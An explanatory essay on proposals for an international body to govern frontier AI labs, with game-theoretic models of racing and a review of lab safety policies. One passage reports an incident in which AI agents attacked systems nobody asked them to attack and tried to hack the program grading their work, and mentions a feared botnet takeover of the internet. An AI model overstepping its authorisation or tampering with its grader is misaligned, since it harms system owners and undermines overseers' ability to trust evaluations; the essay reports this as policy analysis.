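# Could an international AI organisation govern frontier labs and slow the race between them?

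## What is being proposed, and by whom?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Their models need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The cost keeps the number of frontier labs small. These companies mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this a "fragmented system of private governance" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

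A lab is racing when it spends less time or effort on safety than it would if its rivals also spent more, because it doesn't want to fall behind. For example, a lab might be willing to test a new model for three more months if every competitor also waited, but release it now because it expects them to go ahead. A lab that would move just as fast without competitors is not racing, so a promise that others will wait would not slow it.

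Several labs and a growing number of governments now want an international body to set shared safety rules for frontier AI. Its influence would depend largely on what it could do when a lab ignored it. A standards body writes technical or safety rules, such as how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but it may have no power over a company that declines to follow them. An organisation that enforces its rules needs further tools, and three are often suggested. Under licensing, a lab needs permission before it trains or releases certain models, and the regulator can refuse or withdraw that permission. Under conditional access, governments or suppliers provide chips, computing services, models or access to markets only to labs and countries that follow the rules. In an inspection, outsiders check, on site or remotely, whether a lab or country is doing what it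 promised. Inspections are part of verification, which covers all the ways parties to an agreement establish that the others comply.

### What the labs have asked for

OpenAI made its first detailed proposal in *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that projects to build AI systems far more capable than any that then existed would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a lab met safety standards, and restrict how widely the lab deployed a model. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual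 countries could then write them into law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would still decide what an AI may say.

The three also wanted some control over the speed of AI development. They suggested that governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or that everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. A yearly limit would address racing directly, since a lab that has reached the limit gains little by cutting its tests short. It would also require an agreed measure of capability, which the three did not offer.

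Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, telling a summit that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026). On 8 June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a fuller statement in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly because the commercial and national incentives to compete "are hard to escape". One purpose would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep up. They did not say who would belong to the organisation, who would decide when to slow down, or what would happen to a lab that did not comply. Although they wanted a way to slow the field, they also announced a plan in the same document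 to speed up OpenAI's own research. Their first goal for the company was an automated AI researcher, and they expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They believe that safety research needs such a system too.

Later that month, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, Altman asked heads of government for a formal forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and asked the same leaders for structured access to frontier models, a trade framework for chips and critical components that would exclude China, and joint responses to threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

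Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises the article. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would take part. The forum would establish accepted standards, give expert and impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and open the technology to countries and companies that join and obey the rules. Altman modelled it on global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards* reproduces the article's subheading, which says in part that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

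His one short claim about racing was that the forum could help to govern the labs and "guard against" commercial pressure that might push them into an unsafe race.

That is a claim about what the forum *could* do, and "guard against" is vague. The forum might weaken the pressures themselves, for example by assuring each lab that its rivals are also waiting, or it might stop labs from giving in to them, which takes some power to punish. Of the three jobs on Altman's list, only access to the technology works as a reward, and it rewards countries and companies that want a frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have one, so to give the labs whose racing worries him a reason to comply, governments would have to tie something those labs need, perhaps chips or customers, to the same rules. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because labs train their models inside data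 centres that outsiders can barely see into. It also cites analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

In July, staff from several rival labs also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

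In September, Amodei (2026) also used the word "pacing", in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By this he means that labs take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been improving much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could be able to take over the entire internet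 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, a view of its staff, its systems and its training process. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other labs.
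2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to be legally difficult and to need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible and with due regard for how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei does not specify whether a new organisation would carry out his steps, but they do separate tasks that Altman's forum combines. A company can let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but doing so does not slow its competitors. Limits on progress address racing directly, but they require every serious rival to accept them. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing would gain time without the labs losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. That assurance will appeal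 to American politicians but gives China less reason to join.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction that month. Lehane called for mandatory national rules in the United States, standards that the labs would write together in the meantime, and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains that it is modelled on the American self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, with common measurements and incident reports. OpenAI again wanted the United States to lead.

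### What governments have asked for

On the same day, 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the appeal, and 22 leaders had joined it by then, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They represented the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and it included 21 countries when the Dutch government published the call on 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

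The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They wanted members of the United Nations (UN) to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The leaders did not mention licences, penalties or a slowdown. Such an institution could call governments together over a dangerous model, but the governments would have to decide what to do.

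Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so no signatory is the home government of any of them. The European Commission's signature still carries some weight, because the European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during its coming G20 presidency.

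Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. So did Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, together with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral AI. The United States, China and Google did not sign. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results. Companies are to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration has the support of more of the influential governments than the September text had, and of some labs,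 but it creates no new body and drops the earlier proposal for an international institution.

### Three forms the organisation could take

These proposals differ most in who would belong to the organisation and why anyone would have to obey it. They fall into three groups on that basis, though several fit only loosely.

| Form | Who belongs | What it could do | Where its authority comes from | Closest proposals |
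|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Any state that accepts the treaty | Whatever the states write into the treaty, up to inspections and limits on deployment | The consent of member states | OpenAI's 2023 agency; the September call |
| Club led by some states | A leading state and the partners that accept its terms | Set standards and give conditional access to chips, models or markets | The members' own laws, and their control of things that others want | Altman's forum; Amodei's G7 proposal |
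| Industry body | Labs that choose to join | Write rules, audit members, and impose penalties that members have agreed to | The labs' agreement, unless a government agency stands behind it | The planned body of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

A treaty organisation would, in principle, have the widest reach. The UN already has a forum in which to discuss one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) reports that all 193 member states met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But a treaty organisation would have only the powers its members grant it, and China has proposed a world AI organisation of its own. A club could start with fewer signatories and use powers that national governments already have. In June, for example, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two of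 its models briefly, and a US-led club would rely on the same kind of legal authority. The weakness of a club is that labs inside it could still cite a rival outside it as a reason to hurry. An industry body is probably the quickest to set up, but it cannot bind a company that stays out or leaves.

The forms can also be combined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's regulation of its own labs (jurisdictional certification). Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would look like a treaty organisation, but its strength would come from the small club of countries that control the chips. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership. According to the paper, such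 institutions may take years or decades to build, although the first steps have already been taken. That is much longer than Amodei's six to twelve months, which helps explain why the labs talk about voluntary measures first.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four models for an international AI organisation, sorted by the work each would do. A Commission on Frontier AI would give expert advice on where international effort is most useful, if it could keep politics out of its findings. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project would speed up research on reducing the risks, provided it could get access to the labs' models.

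Altman's forum would combine the functions of the first three. It would provide analysis like the Commission, set standards like the Governance Organization and offer access like the Collaborative. Most of this could be useful whether or not any lab slows down. Better analysis helps governments understand what they face, and wider access spreads the benefits, but a lab that waits while its rival releases a model still loses customers. If the forum is to reduce racing, it will have to do so mostly through its standards, and they must bind the rival too. On a related point, Ho and colleagues suggest only "more speculatively" that a Governance Organization and a Collaborative might in some cases counteract the geopolitical factors that make AI more dangerous. They are referring to rivalry between states, while Altman's claim is about commercial pressure on companies.

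## Why might labs race, and what would an international body have to change?

Altman wants his forum to guard against commercial pressure to race. A simple example shows what that would take.

Suppose two equally capable labs are each building a new model, and each can be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If there is a disaster, both labs lose 100, whichever of them causes it. If both labs work at the same pace, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are fast. These numbers are only an illustration.

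A lab's payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of disaster times 100. If both labs are careful, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 42.5. The same sum gives a lab's payoff in the other cases:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 42.5 | −6.5 |
| **Lab is fast** | 61.5 | 12.5 |

A lab gains 19 by going fast, whether its rival is careful (61.5 instead of 42.5) or fast (12.5 instead of −6.5). So both go fast and get 12.5 each, though both would get 42.5 each, with a fifth of the risk, if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not solve it, because a lab that fully believes its rival's promise still does better by going fast.

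A lab that goes fast against a careful rival gains 19, but the rival loses 49, of which 39 is its lost chance at the prize and 10 is its share of the extra danger. A single owner of both labs would count the gain and the losses together and choose caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to race into three parts, using a more detailed model. The contest and the hazard a lab imposes on others come from having rivals, but discounting, which means preferring profits sooner, does not.

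Now suppose the organisation catches a fast lab with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The lab expects to lose pF, so caution becomes the better choice once pF exceeds 19. If the organisation catches every violation, a penalty of 20 is enough. The penalty must exceed 38 if it catches half, and 190, almost twice the prize, if it catches one in ten. Few companies could pay a fine that large, so an organisation with weak inspections would have to threaten something worse than a fine, such as a ban on releasing models.

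Both labs must also face the penalty. If only one does, it will be careful and get −6.5 while its rival gets 61.5. The risk of disaster is then 15% rather than 25%, but the lab that obeys is worse off than it was in the race.

### How much the labs fear a disaster

If the loss from a disaster rises from 100 to 300 and nothing else changes, both labs choose caution without any penalty, though its advantage is only one point. The payoffs for caution and speed are 32.5 and 31.5 against a careful rival, and −36.5 and −37.5 against a fast one.

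In this example, going fast always raises a lab's chance of collecting the prize by 29 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 10. Going fast therefore benefits the lab as long as its loss from a disaster would be less than 2.9 times the value of the prize. With a prize worth 100 and a loss of 200, the organisation would still need an expected penalty above 9 to deter the lab from going fast, but it would need no penalty if the loss were 290 or more.

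The case for enforcement therefore depends on how the labs see the danger, and they may disagree. If one lab rates the harm from a disaster at 300 and the other rates it at 100, the more worried lab is careful and the other moves fast. When no disaster occurs, the fast lab wins nine times out of ten. This gives the worried lab a good reason to ask for rules that bind its rival.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own side. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper accepts that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and raises several kinds of risk, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think. In the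 two-lab example, lowering the value of winning from 100 to 30 would be enough to make caution the better choice, even with the loss from disaster at 100.

If that argument is right, persuasion could partly replace penalties. But it would have to reach every serious competitor, and a company may still have less at stake than the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would do far more harm to everyone else. This could be true even of a lab that fully understands the danger.

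People may also take risks for reasons other than the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. The participants were not running AI companies, and each person's risk fell only on that person, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared disasters. But it suggests that warning labs about the danger may not be enough when they fear falling behind.

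### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Real races have more than two competitors, who don't know exactly how capable the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this AI works without disaster equals that team's safety level.

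A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If everyone's capability is public, the leading team only has to move fast enough to discourage the team in second place. A larger lead lets it be more careful, since its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

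For e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, each increase in what they know raises the risk. A team that sees a rival just behind it has far more reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race than a team that knows nothing about its position. Adding teams also raises the risk in all three rows.

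Both results have exceptions. When capability counts for much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own strength, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach and reaches a conclusion similar to the general result on the number of competitors. It finds that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. An organisation that acted on this finding alone would encourage labs to merge, which would create other problems.

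In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states building a dangerous military technology, but much of the reasoning also fits companies. If k₁ and k₂ are the competitors' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first wins with probability

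e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the two-lab example, decisiveness is the chance that a fast lab beats a careful one, which is set at 90%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, a lab gains from going fast only when that chance is above about 68%. At 60%, both labs would be careful. It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants to a market often do better than the first, since they can learn from the pioneer's spending and mistakes. If labs believe the race is more decisive than it is, they will cut corners without benefiting from it.

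Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. Competitors tend to compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but they cut back sharply on safety when they learn that they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the United States that it was behind but could catch up, and it hurried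 to launch its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test the model, since the researchers chose them to fit it.

The same paper considers the case where the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This case seems closer to that of frontier labs, since a model can do serious damage without being the best in the world.

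### Safer technology can invite more racing

An international organisation could raise the risk of disaster by making AI development safer, because labs may respond by going faster. In the version of the example where a disaster means a loss of 300, both labs are careful. Suppose researchers then make hasty development less dangerous, so that the risk is 10% instead of 15% if one lab is fast, and 15% instead of 25% if both are. If its rival is careful, a lab now gets 51 by going fast and 32.5 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets −2.5 by going fast and −21 by being careful. Both labs therefore go fast, which raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 15% and lowers each lab's payoff from 32.5 to −2.5.

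Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both.

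In one simulation, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state can hold back. Above 20%, both can wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they use only the weaker version. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore start a race that the higher risk had been preventing.

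Safety research can still lower the total risk if the improvement is large enough, even if everyone responds by going faster. In the two-lab example, it would have to bring the risk with two fast labs below 5%. Where enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer lowers the risk. The paper suggests that it may sometimes be better to share safety results only once they are good enough to cut the risk substantially, or to work on making the less powerful version safe.

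Their second result conflicts with the earlier finding that close races are the most dangerous. When enmity is high, a capable competitor that has fallen behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, nobody can wait and learn, so a leader with a close rival must skimp on safety at once. An organisation could not safely assume that either narrowing or widening the gap between labs would slow them down.

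### When labs might slow down without being forced

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

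One reason for hope is that labs compete again with every new model. Suppose the two labs in the example, with a disaster cost of 100, play repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. A lab that breaks this truce gains 19 once and loses 30 in every later round. Staying careful is therefore better for a lab that values each round at least 39% as much as the one before. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to 62%. (These figures leave out the chance that a disaster ends the game.) The truce also fails if labs expect the next model to settle the whole contest, because neither would then have later rounds to lose.

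Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models this for two companies that care only about profit. Each can develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits. "Pacing" means that, once both companies have reached the threshold, neither moves ahead of it.

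The outcome depends on the danger, λ, which the model measures as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unprofitable as it actually is. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company does what it expects the other to do.
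- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. The low and high cases match the two-lab example with disaster costs of 100 and 300. In the middle case, by contrast, an organisation might need only to convince each lab that the others will hold back.

The formulas also help with the puzzle about safety research, because they separate two effects it can have. Research that raises the threshold faster (a higher g) shortens the time it takes to be safe and makes pacing easier to sustain, but research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold (a lower λ) makes pacing harder to sustain.

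Secrecy weakens pacing in the middle case. Labs use models internally before releasing them, so a lab can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone can respond. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a lab that speeds up unnoticed for six months gets ahead by three months of full-speed work. If detection takes longer than a certain time, pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could reveal internal progress early. But when λ is low, even instant detection doesn't help, because a rival can respond only by racing, which both companies already prefer.

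The model has two companies that both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another recent race model, also assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may have many. A truce would probably be harder to keep among several labs that disagree about the risk, because the least worried lab could break it for everyone.

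### What the organisation could change

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of these factors correspond to payoffs in the two-lab example.

| Factor | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the others to be careful | The probability it gives to a careful rival |
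| Shared upside | Labs gain a lot if all are careful | 42.5 |
| Low exposure | A careful lab loses little if its rival is fast | −6.5 |
| Low advantage | A fast lab gains little over a careful one | 61.5 |
| Shared downside | Labs lose a lot if all are fast | 12.5 |

Labs are more likely to cooperate when the payoffs from cooperating (42.5 and −6.5) rise and the payoffs from racing (61.5 and 12.5) fall. Penalties are the most direct way to lower the payoffs from racing. Askell and colleagues think something similar explains why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't abandon safety: regulation, legal liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

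Reassurance can slow a race only if a lab would be careful once it trusted its rival to be. Suppose one hasty lab raises the risk of disaster to 30%, a second raises it only to 35%, and a disaster counts as a loss of 100. A lab facing a careful rival now gets 42.5 from caution and 33 from speed. Facing a fast rival, it gets −23 from caution and −2.5 from speed. Each lab does better by matching the other, and caution has the higher expected payoff if the lab thinks its rival is more than about 68% likely to be careful. An organisation that could give labs that confidence would not need to punish anyone. In its 2019 summary of the Askell paper, OpenAI suggested that labs could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to high standards and working together on ways to measure safety.

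If labs share the gains, each has less to lose by coming second. In the original example, if the winner had to give about 28 of its 100 to the loser, both labs would choose caution even without a penalty. Labs could share gains through shared access to models or a joint project, although competition authorities may object to rivals dividing a market's rewards.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain of this type between states. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the state that is behind gives up the most dangerous line of research. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can work where cash fails, because a state that receives technology stays close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks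 the deal. If it accepted regular payments instead, it would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

The organisation could also reduce the time labs lose by being careful, for example by giving careful labs faster tests, shared tools or quick approval. In the original example, cutting a fast lab's chance of beating a careful one from 90% to 65% would be enough to make both careful. This avoids risk compensation because it speeds up careful work without making hasty work any safer.

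Providing information alone is a less reliable way to slow the race. In the original example, both labs already know everything and still go fast. If the organisation published detailed comparisons of the labs' unreleased models, it might show them that they are nearly level in a race where small leads decide the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness most dangerous in that case. Faster monitoring can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models companies that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rivals are rational. When detection is quick, a company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and restore it only once detection becomes very fast.

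In most of the models that warn against openness, competitors decide only once, so a lab that learns about its rival can only adjust its own corner-cutting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness helps because labs can respond later to what they see. An organisation might get much of that benefit by having evaluators report whether each lab is within the agreed limits, without revealing the lab's progress. A lab would then learn when its rival had broken the agreement, but not that the rival was only a few weeks behind.

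## How much does competition affect what frontier labs do?

Race models assume that rivals make a lab less careful. Lab leaders say this is true, and some labs' written policies allow for it. It is harder to tell from the labs' conduct whether competition has this effect.

### What the leaders say

In 2026 Amodei and Hassabis both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down on their own, as Semafor reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement to the US government signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, likewise describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. When Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang,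 who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

These leaders know the pressure at first hand, and admitting that your company moves faster than is safe is unflattering. But the admission also shifts responsibility from the speaker to rivals and governments. "Cannot" is also too strong, since Anthropic delayed some work on its own two months later. The leaders seem to mean that they are unwilling to accept what they would lose by slowing down alone. OpenAI's public position is different. Lehane wrote in September that the company will slow or stop when going ahead would be unacceptably risky, "as we have done before".

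### What company policies allow

Several labs have published policies setting out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. If competition affects what labs do, the parts of these policies about rivals should reflect it.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the policy's exception for competitors' behaviour grew. In the first version, it was a footnote about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might relax its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent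 protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic previously planned strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, it used to commit to security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing future models, and now recommends that level of security to the whole industry. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

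The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore rewrote its promises because of a race it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose. The policy now has three commitments that depend on competitors:

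- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace its whole research staff, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it loses the lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
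- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the main concern in race models. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. But the organisation could make use of the second commitment. If inspectors could show that the other labs were careful, Anthropic's existing promise would require it to be at least as careful.

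OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Critics singled out the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI, the framework was still the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The company began preparing another version that August. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind likewise warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

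These clauses are good evidence that competition affects what labs are willing to promise, but weaker evidence that it affects what they do, since a lab may never use the permission it has given itself. Anthropic also had a reason besides competition for the 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

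### What the labs have done

The most direct allegation of corner-cutting concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A race would produce shorter reviews, but so could automation. OpenAI said that month that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, and such tests can take far less time than human review. To show that competition led OpenAI to cut corners, one would need evidence that the shorter reviews missed more problems and that OpenAI would have taken longer if its rivals had.

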